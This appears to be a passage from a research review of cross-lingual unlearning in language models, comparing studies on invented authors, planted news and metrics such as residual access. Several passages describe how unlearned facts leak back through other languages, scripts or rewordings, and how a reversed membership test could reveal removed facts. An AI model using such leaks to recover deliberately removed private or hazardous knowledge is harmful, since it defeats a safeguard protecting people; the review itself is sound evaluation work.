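The German and Turkish rows are surprising because English unlearning caused large losses even though the models had hardly anything to unlearn in English. The model that learned the authors in German scored only 16 on English questions about them, but English unlearning took 41 points off its German score, while Chinese unlearning took off 3. The model that learned them in Turkish scored 11 in English, and English unlearning took 55 points off its Turkish score of 99. General damage can't explain these losses, because the same models' scores for the other authors fell by only 1 or 2 points in German and Turkish.

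Xiang and colleagues suggest that a model taught facts in German can access them when asked in English but can't express them in English. When they asked the German-taught model in English but told it to answer in German, its score rose by 33 points. Across the 20 language pairs, unlearning tended to transfer more where this gain was larger. The correlation was 0.50, so the gains account for about a quarter of the variation in transfer. The researchers' measurements inside the model also suggest that the change happens mainly at the output stage.

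This explanation does not easily account for the Chinese results. The model taught in Chinese gained 11 points when asked in English and told to answer in Chinese, which suggests some shared access, but unlearning in English did not change its Chinese score.

### When a model has little to lose

Transfer in the opposite direction is much harder to measure because the English-taught model mentioned earlier scored only 10 to 15 in the other languages before unlearning. Unlearning in English lowered those scores by 4 to 9 points. The German and Russian scores fell by about 60%. This is better transfer than in the German-taught model, where the loss was 41 points out of 90, or about 46%.

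These shares are unreliable, though. With a margin of 3 points, the German loss could be anything from a third of the starting score to nearly all of it. The 11 points may not reflect knowledge, either. A wrong but plausible guess can earn a few points, while a refusal earns almost none. If English unlearning made the model refuse more German questions about these authors, its German score would fall even if it had never known the answers in German. A retain-only model's score would show how much of the 11 points came from guessing, but the transfer results compare each unlearned model only with the same model before unlearning.

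Gemma avoids part of this problem because it transferred facts between languages far better. After learning the authors only in English, it scored 86 in German, 47 in Russian and 31 in Turkish. English unlearning removed 73, 40 and 29 of those points, or about 85% or more in each language. When Gemma had learned the authors in all five languages, the same English unlearning removed only 39 of its 97 points in Russian. This is a single run, but it suggests that English unlearning removes most of the knowledge that transferred from English to other languages, and much less of what the model learned directly in those languages.

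### Script, family and pretraining coverage

Xiang and colleagues conclude that unlearning transfers better between languages that share a script or a family, and best between languages that share both. They also conclude that it transfers more strongly from languages with high coverage in pretraining (English and Chinese) than from the others. The Qwen model that learned the authors in all five languages is the fairest test of these claims, because it scored at least 92 in each language before unlearning.

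| Unlearned in | English (95) | German (95) | Turkish (92) | Russian (97) | Chinese (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −88 ± 3 | −45 ± 14 | −49 ± 10 | −19 ± 10 | −8 ± 5 |
| German | −39 ± 11 | −84 ± 9 | −28 ± 10 | −21 ± 11 | −8 ± 3 |
| Turkish | −32 ± 13 | −30 ± 13 | −87 ± 3 | −11 ± 5 | −5 ± 3 |
| Russian | −13 ± 8 | −13 ± 8 | −11 ± 4 | −85 ± 10 | −7 ± 4 |
| Chinese | −11 ± 7 | −13 ± 9 | −13 ± 5 | −18 ± 10 | −90 ± 3 |

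The claim about script holds up well. Between two different languages in Latin script, the loss was 28 to 49 points, and for every other pair it was 5 to 21. Unlearning in English lowered the Turkish score by 49 points and the Russian score by 19, and the intervals for those two losses don't overlap. The spelling of names may matter more than the script itself. "Al-Kuwaiti" probably looks the same in English, German and Turkish but not in Russian or Chinese, so training that makes those letters less likely in English could make them less likely in Turkish too.

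The evidence for an effect of language family is weaker. Unlearning in English lowered the Russian score by 19 points and the Chinese score by 8, but the intervals overlap, and the order was reversed in the three-language model. Unlearning in Russian lowered the English and German scores by 13 points each, about the same as unlearning in Chinese did (11 and 13). The single-language models offer a little evidence that family matters. The model taught in Russian lost 11 points after unlearning in German and 3 after Turkish, and the model taught in German lost 10 after Russian and 3 after Chinese. These differences are larger than the margins of error, but small. German shares both script and family with English, yet unlearning in English lowered the German score no more than the Turkish one, either here or in the single-language models.

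The claim about coverage applies mainly to English. Chinese was one of the two weakest sources in the five-language model, behind Turkish. In the single-language models, English does appear to affect other languages more than they affect it. Unlearning in English lowered Turkish scores by 55 points, while unlearning in Turkish lowered English scores by 16. In the five-language model, the corresponding losses were 49 and 32 points, with overlapping intervals.

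Two effects can differ even if their intervals overlap. If the researchers used the same five sets of authors for every language, comparing languages within each set could reveal differences that don't show in the separate intervals. However, the intervals account only for the choice of authors. Each row comes from one fine-tuned model, and fine-tuning again might have given different numbers.

Gemma's five-language model gave broadly similar results. Unlearning in English lowered scores by 76 points in Turkish, 70 in German, 39 in Russian and 11 in Chinese, while unlearning in Chinese lowered scores by 10 points or fewer in every other language. Unlearning in Turkish had much less effect on other languages than it did in Qwen, lowering English and German scores by only about 15 points. These results come from single runs on 40 questions, so they are noisy. In one Gemma model, for example,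 unlearning in Russian raised the German score from 18 to 48.

Unlearning with gradient ascent and NPO also transferred between languages, sometimes more strongly than with DPO. For authors the model had been taught about in English, unlearning in Russian lowered the English score by 26 points with DPO, 35 with NPO and 68 with gradient ascent. The 68-point drop is hard to interpret because gradient ascent tends to damage a model generally, and Xiang and colleagues' results for the authors the model was supposed to retain cover only DPO.

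### Planted news stories

An earlier experiment used false news instead of invented people. In *Learn and Unlearn in Multilingual LLMs Safety*, Lu and Koehn (2024) added a false claim to each of 100 real news summaries. For example, they took a true story about an exhibition of AI art at the Museum of Modern Art in New York and added that some of the works contained subliminal messages. The study appeared at the EMNLP conference in 2025 as *Learn and Unlearn*.

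GPT-4o expanded each false story into 20 differently worded articles, which the researchers translated into eight languages. They then trained nine copies of Llama 3 8B on the true stories in English and the false ones in a different language for each copy: English, German, French, Chinese, Russian, Javanese, Urdu, Hausa or Armenian. Another model, trained only on the true stories, almost never produced the false claims. Unlike Xiang and colleagues' comparisons, this one rules out lucky guessing.

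The false claims spread from every language. Out of 100 questions about them, each model repeated the claim at least 60 times when asked in the language of the false articles. Spread to other languages was uneven. The Hausa-trained model repeated claims 82 times in Hausa and, by one of the paper's figures, at most 11 times in any other language. (By another, English questions drew out at least 20 whatever the source language.)

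Lu and Koehn then used gradient difference to unlearn the false claims, with freshly written articles as the forget set. For stories planted in English, unlearning in English removed 94% of the false answers across all question languages. For stories planted in other languages, the result depended on the language of the forget set. The table gives the change in the number of false answers.

| Language of forget set | Asked in English | Asked in the story's language | Asked in other high-resource languages | Asked in low-resource languages |
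|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −90% | −55% | −63% | smaller fall, sometimes a rise |
| The story's language | +11% | −97% | little change | −84% |
| 20 unrelated languages | +30% | not given separately | +25% | +117% |
| Half English, half the story's language | nearly all removed | nearly all removed | nearly all removed | nearly all removed |

These results fit Gemma's. Unlearning in English removed facts that the model had learned in English, even when the questions were in other languages. It removed only about half of the facts learned in another language when the questions were in that language, and further training didn't help. Unlearning in English had a similar effect on the facts about authors that Qwen had learned in German and Turkish.

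The increases in the third row are the strangest finding. Lu and Koehn think that unlearning in many languages pushed the false claims into the remaining languages, but more mundane explanations are possible. Few false answers came from low-resource languages to begin with, so a rise of 117% may represent a modest number of answers, and the researchers give no confidence intervals. The retain set also contained new articles about the same events, which may have made the models more likely to discuss them.

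The second row also needs caution, since some of the false answers may have disappeared simply because the model had become worse at answering anything. When the researchers repeated the procedure on the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 and tested it on mathematics and science questions, unlearning in the story's language lowered accuracy from 77% to 30% in Chinese, from 64% to 26% in Urdu and from 30% to 7% in Hausa. The mixed forget set did almost no such damage and is by far the best of the four, but using it requires knowing which language the false story came from. Lu and Koehn propose identifying that language by checking in which one the model predicts the text best.

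A forget set in a related language was a poor substitute. Unlearning in Dutch removed 27 false answers from the German-trained model, but unlearning in Hindi removed only 3 from the Urdu-trained one. Hindi and Urdu are very similar when spoken but use different scripts, so this pair at least fits the pattern in Qwen.

### When English itself isn't unlearned

All these comparisons assume that unlearning succeeded in the source language. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning*, describe a case where it largely failed. They invented 40 people with seven attributes each, such as a birthday, a job and a hobby, and wrote one question per attribute in English, German, Chinese, Russian and Korean. They trained Llama 2 7B and Qwen2-7B in all five languages until both models answered almost perfectly, then unlearned some of the people in English only. For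 Llama 3.1 8B, they used Hindi, Spanish and Thai instead of Chinese, Russian and Korean.

Llama 2's English answers about the unlearned people still scored 0.87 out of 1 for word overlap, compared with 0.90 or 0.91 in German, Korean and Russian. Overlap probably overstates what the model remembered, because the answers follow a template, so a sentence with the wrong hobby still has most of the right words. Exact matches fell further, to 36% in English and to between 57% and 64% in the other languages.

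Qwen2 scored zero on both measures in every language except Chinese because it had switched to answering in Chinese, so the zeros don't show complete forgetting. Hwang and colleagues therefore had ChatGPT judge whether each answer contained the right information, whatever language it was in. The table shows the share of questions about the unlearned people that still got a correct answer after unlearning with gradient difference.

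| Model | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.43 | German 0.57, Chinese 0.64, Korean 0.64, Russian 0.64 |
| Qwen2 | 0.43 | Russian 0.36, German 0.43, Chinese 0.64, Korean 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.57 | German 0.50, Hindi 0.50, Spanish 0.50, Thai 0.57 |

Only Llama 2 forgot more in English than in every other language. Qwen2 retained as much in English as in German, and more than in Russian. Llama 3.1 retained as much in English as in Thai, and slightly more than in German, Hindi or Spanish. So for the two more multilingual models, these figures are evidence of weak unlearning in general, but little evidence for or against a barrier between languages.

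The scores in the table are also very coarse. All are multiples of one-fourteenth, which suggests that the forget set had just two people and 14 questions. The gap between 0.43 and 0.64 would then be three answers. Guessing would also produce some correct answers. Gender has two possible values in this dataset, and religion and education have three each, so a model that guessed among the options, with no information about the person, would get about one answer in five right.

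Hwang and colleagues recommend unlearning in all the languages of the training data. With a multilingual forget set, the average share of text in the wrong language fell from 79% to below 1% in Qwen2, and from 22% to below 1% in Llama 3.1. The models went back to answering in the language of the question, but the share of text in the wrong language doesn't measure whether they had forgotten more. A model that answered a German question in German would score perfectly even if it gave the fact it was meant to forget.

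### Invented facts and pretrained ones

A model learns an invented fact very differently from a real one. In pretraining data, the fact that Nabokov wrote *Lolita* may appear in thousands of texts, in many wordings and languages, alongside facts about his life and other books. Xiang and colleagues trained their models on a fixed set of questions and answers about Al-Kuwaiti, repeated six times at the very end of training. When they used several languages, the versions were exact translations in equal amounts. Lu and Koehn's 20 articles per story are closer to ordinary text, but they still trained their models on them only briefly, after pretraining.

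Testing on invented facts could bias the results in either direction. A real fact that appeared in many languages in the training data may have a stronger shared representation, so English unlearning would transfer better than it does for invented authors. Or the model may have learned several separate ways to produce the answer, and English unlearning would leave more of them intact. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not hold for pretrained knowledge, and cite recent work suggesting that the two kinds of knowledge respond differently to unlearning. The comparison of methods in *Editing as Unlearning* also suggests this difference.

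The requests in these experiments are also small and simple, covering two authors and 40 short questions. This may be a fair test of one person's request for removal, but it is a poor test of removing a whole subject, such as how to make a dangerous pathogen, which involves many connected facts, some of which the model can work out from others.

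## How remaining knowledge is measured across languages and wordings

The same unlearned model can pass one test of forgetting and fail another. In Hwang and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2's word-overlap scores fell to zero because it had switched to answering in Chinese. One warning sign was that its overlap scores were also about zero for the people it was supposed to remember, in every language except Chinese, although ChatGPT judged at least 90% of those answers correct.

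### Answers in the wrong language

Researchers call a switch of this kind language confusion. To measure it, Hwang and colleagues cut each answer into overlapping fragments of length $n$ and ran a language detector on every fragment. Their N-Mix score is the percentage of fragments in a language other than the question's:

$$\text{N-Mix}(S_n) = \frac{100}{|S_n|}\sum_{s \in S_n} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{language}(s) \neq \text{language of the question}\big].$$

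Here $S_n$ is the set of fragments, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the two languages differ and 0 otherwise. If the answer to an English question has eight fragments and the detector labels two of them Spanish, the score is 25. The researchers average the score over fragment lengths three to six, because detectors are unreliable on shorter fragments.

After English unlearning, Qwen2 scored 100 for questions in English, German and Russian, 96 for Korean and 0 for Chinese. Llama 3.1 8B scored 99 for English questions, which it tended to answer in Spanish, but 9 for German questions and less than 1 for Hindi, Spanish and Thai.

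The proposed explanation is that gradient ascent penalises only the English answer, so a model that has also learned the Chinese answer can lower its loss by switching language. A control experiment supports this. When the researchers trained Qwen2 on information about the people only in English and then unlearned some of them in English, it kept answering in English. But the explanation leaves open why Qwen2 also answered German and Russian questions in Chinese, although the unlearning never penalised German or Russian words. It did so even when training included a retain loss, which rewards English answers about the people not being unlearned.

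*μ²-Bench* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a subtler case. Before unlearning, a model completed an English answer with "wolves". Afterwards, its most likely next word was the Spanish "lobos", though the rest of the sentence was in English. N-Mix would probably give this answer a low score, because a language detector would label most of its fragments English. A test for the word "wolves" would also miss the problem and count the fact as forgotten.

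A judge that compares meanings should catch both kinds of confusion, but it can make mistakes. In *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) compared their judge, Qwen3.5-27B, with a human rater on answers covering 192 facts. The two agreed about 95% of the time on whether an answer fully disclosed the fact. However, the judge's rate of finding any disclosure, partial or full, was 11 percentage points lower than the human's, so its scores probably understate partial disclosure.

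### Residual access

Researchers can also skip the generated text and measure how likely the model finds the correct answer. They feed it the question and the answer one token at a time, record the probability of each correct token, and take the geometric mean:

$$p = P(a \mid q)^{1/|a|},$$

where $|a|$ is the number of tokens in answer $a$ to question $q$. This works even if the model would have chosen to reply in another language. But the raw number is hard to interpret, because a model that has never heard of Al-Kuwaiti will still give a high probability to predictable words such as "was born in".

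Residual access corrects for this. Skow and colleagues define it as

$$R = \frac{p_U - p_O}{p_{FT} - p_O},$$

where $p_{FT}$ is the average likelihood after the model has learned the facts, $p_U$ is the likelihood after unlearning, and $p_O$ is the likelihood in the retain-only model. Suppose these are 0.80, 0.65 and 0.20 for Hindi questions. Then $R = 0.45/0.60 = 0.75$, so the model has kept three-quarters of what it gained by learning about the authors. The corresponding removal is $1 - R$, or 25%.

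Removal exceeds 100% when unlearning makes the correct answer less likely than it is in a model that never learned it. If unlearning had cut the Hindi likelihood to 0.14, for example, $R$ would be −0.10 and removal 110%. The aim is to match the retain-only model, so exceeding 100% is not better unlearning, and an unnaturally low likelihood may reveal that someone removed the fact.

If the original gain was 0.05, an error of 0.01 in $p_U$ changes residual access by 20 points. When looking for the language with the most residual access, Skow and colleagues therefore exclude any language where the gain was below 0.05 or the likelihood before unlearning was below 0.10.

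Methods also need to be compared at a common stopping point. If one method leaves 60% access in Hindi and another leaves 20%, the difference may arise only because the second trained for longer, damaging the model's English in the process. A method that has barely started forgetting will also score well on the retain set. Skow and colleagues save the model at frequent intervals and use the first version in which removal averages at least 95% across the source languages and reaches at least 90% in each. The access that remains in other languages is then a fairer measure of transfer.

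### Results in 174 combinations of language and script

Skow and colleagues applied this procedure in the Cross-lingual Unlearning Tensor, a benchmark covering 174 combinations of language and script, 101 of them low-resource. They trained 27 copies of each of three small models (Tiny Aya, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B) on TOFU's invented authors, each copy in a different language. They then applied SimNPO, gradient difference and RMU separately to each of the 81 copies to make it forget a tenth of the authors in the language it had learned them in. With 44 more from models taught in three languages, the benchmark has 287 unlearned models.

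The researchers vary the language of the question and the answer separately. Before unlearning, teaching the model about the authors in the dataset had raised the likelihood of correct answers by an average of 0.82 in the language used for teaching. The gain was 0.47 when only the question was in another language, and 0.09 when both the question and the answer were. The table shows how much of these gains unlearning removed, with the retain-only model as the baseline.

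| Method | Question and answer in unlearning language | Only question in another language | Both in another language | Other languages with at least 90% removal | Access left in worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 97% | 91% | 82% | 30% | 49% |
| Gradient difference | 100% | 96% | 111% | 71% | 26% |
| RMU | 100% | 91% | 64% | 18% | 75% |

RMU left the most knowledge accessible, which is surprising because it scrambles the model's internal states, which languages are supposed to share. Skow and colleagues applied it at the eighth layer, which may be too early to reach the shared concept space.

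Gradient difference looks best on average, with mean removal of 111%, but 29% of the other languages fell short of 90%. The average is misleading because languages pushed far below the retain-only level offset those that kept some of the knowledge. In 12 of the 70 models for which the researchers ranked languages by remaining access, no eligible language kept any access. Gradient difference tends to damage models generally, so some of this removal may be damage rather than transfer.

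When the question was in another language but the answer stayed in the unlearning language, all three methods still removed more than 90% of access to the knowledge. With SimNPO and RMU, most of the leakage appeared only when the answer changed language too. This fits the idea that unlearning mainly blocks output in one language, although we would expect some of this pattern anyway, because training directly penalised those same answers in the unlearning language.

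With RMU, the language that kept the most access was Russian in 27 of the 70 models and English in 10, so it was not always a low-resource language. With SimNPO, no language kept the most access in more than five models. Languages that had gained the most also tended to lose the most, with rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.86 for SimNPO when both question and answer were in another language. But the likelihood before unlearning is used to calculate both the gain and the loss, so some correlation is automatic.

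### The same question in different letters or words

An unlearned fact can survive a change of script within a single language. Skow and colleagues made a model unlearn facts using Hindi questions in Latin letters, with the answers in the usual Devanagari script. One question was which genre an invented author, Kalkidan Abera, mainly writes in. The likelihood of the correct answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001 when the question was in Latin letters, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when it was in Devanagari.

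Across 16 training runs, unlearning had a much stronger effect when the test questions used the same script as the unlearning questions. The difference in log-likelihood was 6.05 for SimNPO, which makes the answer about 420 times less likely, and 8.26 for RMU, which makes it about 3,900 times less likely. These results call for caution because the runs stopped after 100 training steps, regardless of how much the model had forgotten. The Latin spelling also used scholarly accent marks that Hindi speakers rarely type, so it may have been unusually unfamiliar to the models.

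If a change of letters is enough to cause it, cross-lingual failure may be one case of a wider sensitivity to wording. Skow and colleagues lean towards this view and also tested 25 types of English paraphrase. After unlearning with SimNPO, the correct answer was most accessible in all three models when the question was reworded with a different modal verb. It was more accessible with these questions than with other paraphrases in 68% of comparisons, down from 78% before unlearning. These wordings were therefore easier to answer even before unlearning. A few other types, such as those that rearrange clauses (from 55% to 59%), gained only a few points.

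Some evidence suggests that rewording a question rarely recovers an unlearned fact. In *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026) taught Llama-3.1-8B facts about recent events in ten languages, made it unlearn them using one wording per question, and then tested three other wordings. Averaged over these three, word overlap with the correct answer was between 3.7 points lower and 1.6 points higher than for the original wording. Rewording reduced overlap more for facts the model was supposed to keep, by up to 20.7 points. However, the average could hide a single wording that recovers a forgotten fact, which is all a user would need to get the information.

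Leakage clearly depends on the language of the answer as well as the wording of the question. If only wording mattered, leakage would grow as the question looked less like the one used for unlearning, so it would be small for paraphrases, larger for a new script and largest for a new language. The paraphrase and Hindi results fit this pattern, but the results for the 174 combinations don't. Translating only the question left less than 10% of access on average, which is less than respelling a Hindi question restored. The different stopping rules may explain some of this difference.

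Shao and colleagues asked questions in the language used for unlearning and told the model to answer in another. This should have recovered the facts if unlearning had only blocked output in one language, but average overlap for the unlearned facts fell from 0.066 to 0.024. Overlap also fell for facts the model was meant to keep, so the instruction itself made answering harder. A few combinations, such as Arabic questions with Thai answers, leaked more.

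### Scoring a fact across all its languages

Separate scores for each language don't show whether the same facts survive in each. A model that still answers half the questions in German and half in Russian may have lost the same half of the facts in both languages, or it may still be able to give every fact in one language or the other.

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Beyond Language*, therefore score facts rather than languages. They wrote 19 questions about each of 200 invented people and translated them into nine languages. They taught Llama 3.1 8B the answers in eight of the ten languages, unlearned some people in the same eight, and held out Afrikaans and Spanish for testing. Each fact $i$ gets a forgetting score,

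$$S_i = 1 - \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l \in L} \text{SE}(q_{i,l}, a_{i,l}),$$

where $L$ is the set of languages tested and SE is 1 if a judge finds that the model's answer means the same as the correct one, and 0 otherwise. A fact that the model still gives in two of eight languages scores 0.75. A second version uses the likelihood of the correct answer in place of SE.

The Knowledge Separability Score measures how well $S_i$ distinguishes facts in the forget set from those in the retain set. Its main version is the area under the ROC curve, which equals

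$$P(S_i > S_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(S_i = S_j)$$

for a random fact $i$ from the forget set and a random fact $j$ from the retain set. A score of 1 means that the model has forgotten every target fact more thoroughly than any other, and 0.5 is chance. The other version, the area under the precision–recall curve, is stricter when the forget set is small. It depends on how many of the most thoroughly forgotten facts were actually targets, and chance is the forget set's share of all facts.

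The table gives the likelihood-based results for NPO and for a method that prunes parts of the model.

| Method | Share of people unlearned | ROC, trained languages | ROC, held-out languages | Precision–recall, trained languages | Precision–recall, held-out languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 1% | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| NPO | 5% | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Pruning | 1% | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
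| Pruning | 5% | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

When 1% of the people are unlearned, pruning scores nearly as well as NPO on ROC but far worse on precision–recall. There were only 38 target facts and 3,762 others, so if pruning erased even 5% of the others, the wrongly erased facts would outnumber the targets by about five to one.

The low scores in Afrikaans and Spanish are harder to interpret. They could mean that the target facts survived there, or equally that the model had never learned much about anyone in those languages, so the targets didn't stand out from the rest.

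The Knowledge Persistence Score is more direct. It measures how many of the target facts that the model has forgotten in one language it can still give in another.

$$ps(l_1, l_2) = \frac{\text{target facts forgotten in } l_1 \text{ but still answered in } l_2}{\text{target facts forgotten in } l_1}$$

The researchers average this over the comparison languages $l_2$. With NPO, the average across the eight trained languages was 0.15 after unlearning 1% of the people, 0.37 after 3% and 0.31 after 5%. In the held-out languages it was 0.10 to 0.15. So facts persisted even though the forget set covered every language the model had learned them in.

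Facts forgotten in English were the least likely to survive in other languages. At 3%, the score was 0.17 for English and 0.44 for Hebrew and Tamil. Perhaps the model's knowledge of the facts is strongest in English, so by the time a fact is lost in English, it has been lost in most other languages. The 0.17 is an average over the seven other languages, so the chance that a fact survives in at least one of them could be much higher.

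*Knowledge Beyond Language* holds out only two languages, both Indo-European and written in Latin script. The same group's *μ²-Bench* covers 250 invented people and twelve languages, and holds out two languages in Latin script and two in other scripts. In one setting the model learns the facts in English, German, Indonesian and Afrikaans, and in the other it learns them in Chinese, Greek, Macedonian and Thai. The researchers tested whether script or resource level affected forgetting in the held-out languages and found no general trend, whereas Xiang and colleagues did find one.

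They also report the percentage by which the unlearned model's separability falls short of a retain-only model's. In principle, the retain-only model shows the score that perfect unlearning would get, but they trained it in the held-out languages as well, so in those languages it has learned far more about the retained people than the unlearned model ever did. A model that had forgotten exactly the right facts would still fall short of it there.

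*μ²-Bench* shows that likelihood and judged answers can diverge widely. In the second setting, after gradient difference was used to unlearn 1% of the people, the average likelihood of the correct answers in the trained languages was similar in the two models, at 45% in Gemma3-12B and 42% in Qwen2.5-7B. But the judge found 74% of Gemma's answers correct and only 11% of Qwen's. A model usually writes its most likely word, so it can still write the correct one after that word has lost half its probability.

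The stopping rule also affects these results. The researchers chose training settings that kept the likelihood of retained answers at about 90% of its original value, rather than settings that produced equal forgetting. With 5% of the people to unlearn, Gemma still correctly answered at least 98% of the target questions in the trained languages after gradient ascent, so that comparison provides almost no evidence about how forgetting spreads. LingTea, a method designed for multilingual unlearning, ranked first in 72 of 84 comparisons in the held-out languages and 58 of 84 in the trained ones.

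### Requests that apply in one language only

Shao and colleagues point out that whether more transfer is better depends on the request, although it counts as better in all these scores. Their benchmark, CLLPU, has one set of facts that the model should forget in every language and another that it should forget in one language but still give in the other nine. The second set is a stress test of whether anyone can control how far forgetting spreads. They don't present it as data deletion, since the model keeps the facts.

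The benchmark pairs each target with a similar fact that the model should keep. For example, it may pair a target about Hurricane Helene with a fact about Hurricane Milton. The table shows average word overlap with the correct answers, from 0 to 1, for three of the six methods.

| Facts and language of question | Before unlearning | Retain-only model | Gradient difference | NPO | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
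| **To forget in every language** | | | | | |
| Targets, unlearning language | 0.77 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Targets, other languages | 0.77 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Paired facts, other languages | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| **To forget in one language** | | | | | |
| Targets, unlearning language | 0.82 | – | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Targets, other languages | 0.81 | – | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

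No method kept forgetting within one language. Overlap in the other languages should have stayed near 0.81, but it never rose above 0.18.

When forgetting should be universal, comparison with the retain-only model suggests that methods forget too much in other languages on average. The retain-only model never learned the targets and has an overlap score of 0.21, and all the unlearned models score below that in the other languages. Applying the residual-access formula to these scores gives about −0.17 for NPO. Shao and colleagues instead conclude that methods forget too little in other languages, because overlap is higher there than in the unlearning language.

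The methods had also overshot in the unlearning language, where the equivalent removal for NPO was about 123%. Without a rule to stop training at equal forgetting, this overshoot could account for much of the apparent transfer. The methods also badly damaged the paired facts in the other languages, so much of the forgetting there wasn't specific to the targets.

A membership test supports the same conclusion. It is meant to distinguish facts the model was trained on from facts it has never seen, and a score of 0.5 is chance. One version scored 0.97 before unlearning, 0.46 for the retain-only model and 0.20 after NPO. After NPO, the forgotten facts looked less familiar to the model than unseen ones, so an attacker could find them by reversing the test.

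Averages over language pairs also hide leaks. After gradient difference in Bengali, overlap for the target facts was still 0.52 in English, while unlearning in English left it at 0.01 in Bengali. General benchmarks can similarly understate damage. In the tests meant to affect one language, gradient ascent lowered accuracy on a multilingual reading test only from 81% to 79%, but overlap for the paired facts in the unlearning language fell from 0.83 to 0.08.

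### Translation errors

Mistranslated questions can distort tests of both unlearning and editing. The best measurement of their effect comes from mathematics. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) re-examined MGSM, a set of 250 school maths problems professionally translated into ten languages. One German version asked how many girls were in the scouts, while the English asked how many were not. The program that extracted the models' answers also misread French numbers, which use a comma as the decimal point.

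GPT-5 originally scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French. Reading the numbers correctly raised its French score by about 10 points, and correcting the questions raised it by another 8.4. The gap between the languages fell from 17.6 points to 1.2.

Unlearning benchmarks face the same risks on a larger scale and mostly use machine translation. Shao and colleagues warn that a translator may turn "which city" into "where", so that a country or a venue becomes an acceptable answer. They therefore gave their translation model the underlying fact along with the English question, and people checked samples of the results. For *μ²-Bench*, human reviewers checked translations back into English instead of the text in the target languages, and the researchers acknowledge that native speakers might have caught more errors.

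Skow and colleagues translated with GPT-5.2. Another OpenAI model chose its translations over those of a dedicated translation system about 95% of the time, but this is weak evidence of absolute quality in low-resource languages. In 19 languages, more than half the question–answer pairs failed a back-translation check. The researchers excluded only four languages, and only from the candidates for teaching the models.

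Benchmarks also differ in which script they use for names, which may affect how far unlearning spreads. *Knowledge Beyond Language* keeps names in Latin letters in every language, while Skow and colleagues write the author's name in Devanagari in their Devanagari question.

Residual access gives some protection against translation errors because it compares three models on the same questions. A mistranslated question should lower the likelihood of the correct answer both before and after unlearning, so the error shouldn't be mistaken for forgetting. Errors in the forget set are still a problem. If the questions in a translated forget set are about the wrong fact, the model will unlearn that fact, and the intended one will remain in every other language, which will look like a transfer failure.

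## Tests on knowledge from pretraining, including hazardous knowledge

Most real unlearning requests concern knowledge a model learned from the web during pretraining, such as a person's private details or dangerous biology. This knowledge is harder to test than invented facts because it appears in the training data in many wordings, and usually nobody knows in which languages. The language matters because, in the tests with planted news stories, English unlearning worked much better on stories planted in English than on those planted in other languages.

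Researchers also have no exact retain-only model. To make one for Nabokov, developers would have to delete every text that mentions him, in every language, and pretrain again. Without such a model, researchers can't calculate residual access, because they don't know how well a model that had never read about Nabokov would guess the answers. They have to compare the unlearned model with the original one, or with chance on a multiple-choice test.

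Knowledge about famous people is harder to remove. In *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) left celebrities and former US presidents out of their tests. They considered it impractical to remove knowledge about such people without damaging the model, because it appears in so many documents and is connected to so much other knowledge.

### Invented authors in ten languages

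In *Multilingual Amnesia*, Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) tested unlearning of both invented facts and pretrained knowledge in the same model, Aya-Expanse 8B. For the invented facts, they translated TOFU into nine languages and trained the model on all 200 of its invented authors in those languages and English. They then made the model unlearn two authors in one language at a time. They compared gradient difference, NPO and a version of gradient difference that also penalizes drift from the original model's predictions.

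They also trained a retain-only model, so their average likelihoods can be converted into residual access. The table shows residual access for unlearning in English. A negative value means the likelihood was below the retain-only model's.

| Language of question and answer | Gradient difference | Gradient difference with drift penalty | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −10% | −10% | 18% |
| French | 16% | 3% | 67% |
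| Indonesian | 23% | 11% | 77% |
| Korean | 24% | 14% | 70% |
| Russian | 45% | 33% | 83% |
| Japanese | 56% | 47% | 87% |
| Hebrew | 62% | 51% | 86% |
| Arabic | 65% | 54% | 90% |
| Farsi | 68% | 60% | 94% |
| Hindi | 82% | 72% | 97% |

Farashah and colleagues conclude that the effects of unlearning are mostly confined to the language in which it is done. This fits the Hindi results but not the French ones, where gradient difference removed about five-sixths of the knowledge. General damage explains only a small part of that loss, since the likelihood of correct French answers fell from 0.96 to 0.24 for the unlearned authors but only from 0.97 to 0.87 for the others.

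They also describe the pattern as largely independent of the method, because the three methods' results correlate strongly (0.77 to 0.92). But a high correlation only means that the methods rank the language pairs similarly. The amount of transfer differed greatly, with NPO leaving four times as much access in French as gradient difference did. This may be partly because NPO had also forgotten less in English.

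They also conclude that transfer is often stronger in one direction than the other. With the drift penalty, unlearning in English left 38% of the original likelihood in Russian, while unlearning in Russian left 20% in English. This asymmetry almost disappears with the other two methods. Gradient difference left 50% in Russian and 46% in English, and NPO left about 85% in both.

Their worked example is also unrepresentative. It suggests that French unlearning affects English more than the reverse, but the averages over all the questions about the two authors point slightly the other way, with a likelihood of 0.24 in French after English unlearning and 0.32 in English after French unlearning. In the example, after English unlearning with gradient difference, the model could still name Al-Kuwaiti's literary prize in French, but after French unlearning it got the prize wrong in English.

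### Language similarity and resources

To find out which languages affect each other most, Farashah and colleagues used a database of language features to measure the distance between each pair. Differences in syntax predicted transfer best, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.40. The correlations were 0.22 to 0.30 for differences in the set of speech sounds and 0.12 to 0.17 for other phonological differences.

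Even syntax therefore accounts for only 12% to 16% of the variation. The reported p-values (below 0.001 for syntax) are probably too low. Each language appears in 18 of the 90 ordered language pairs, so one unusual language, such as Hindi, can influence many data points.

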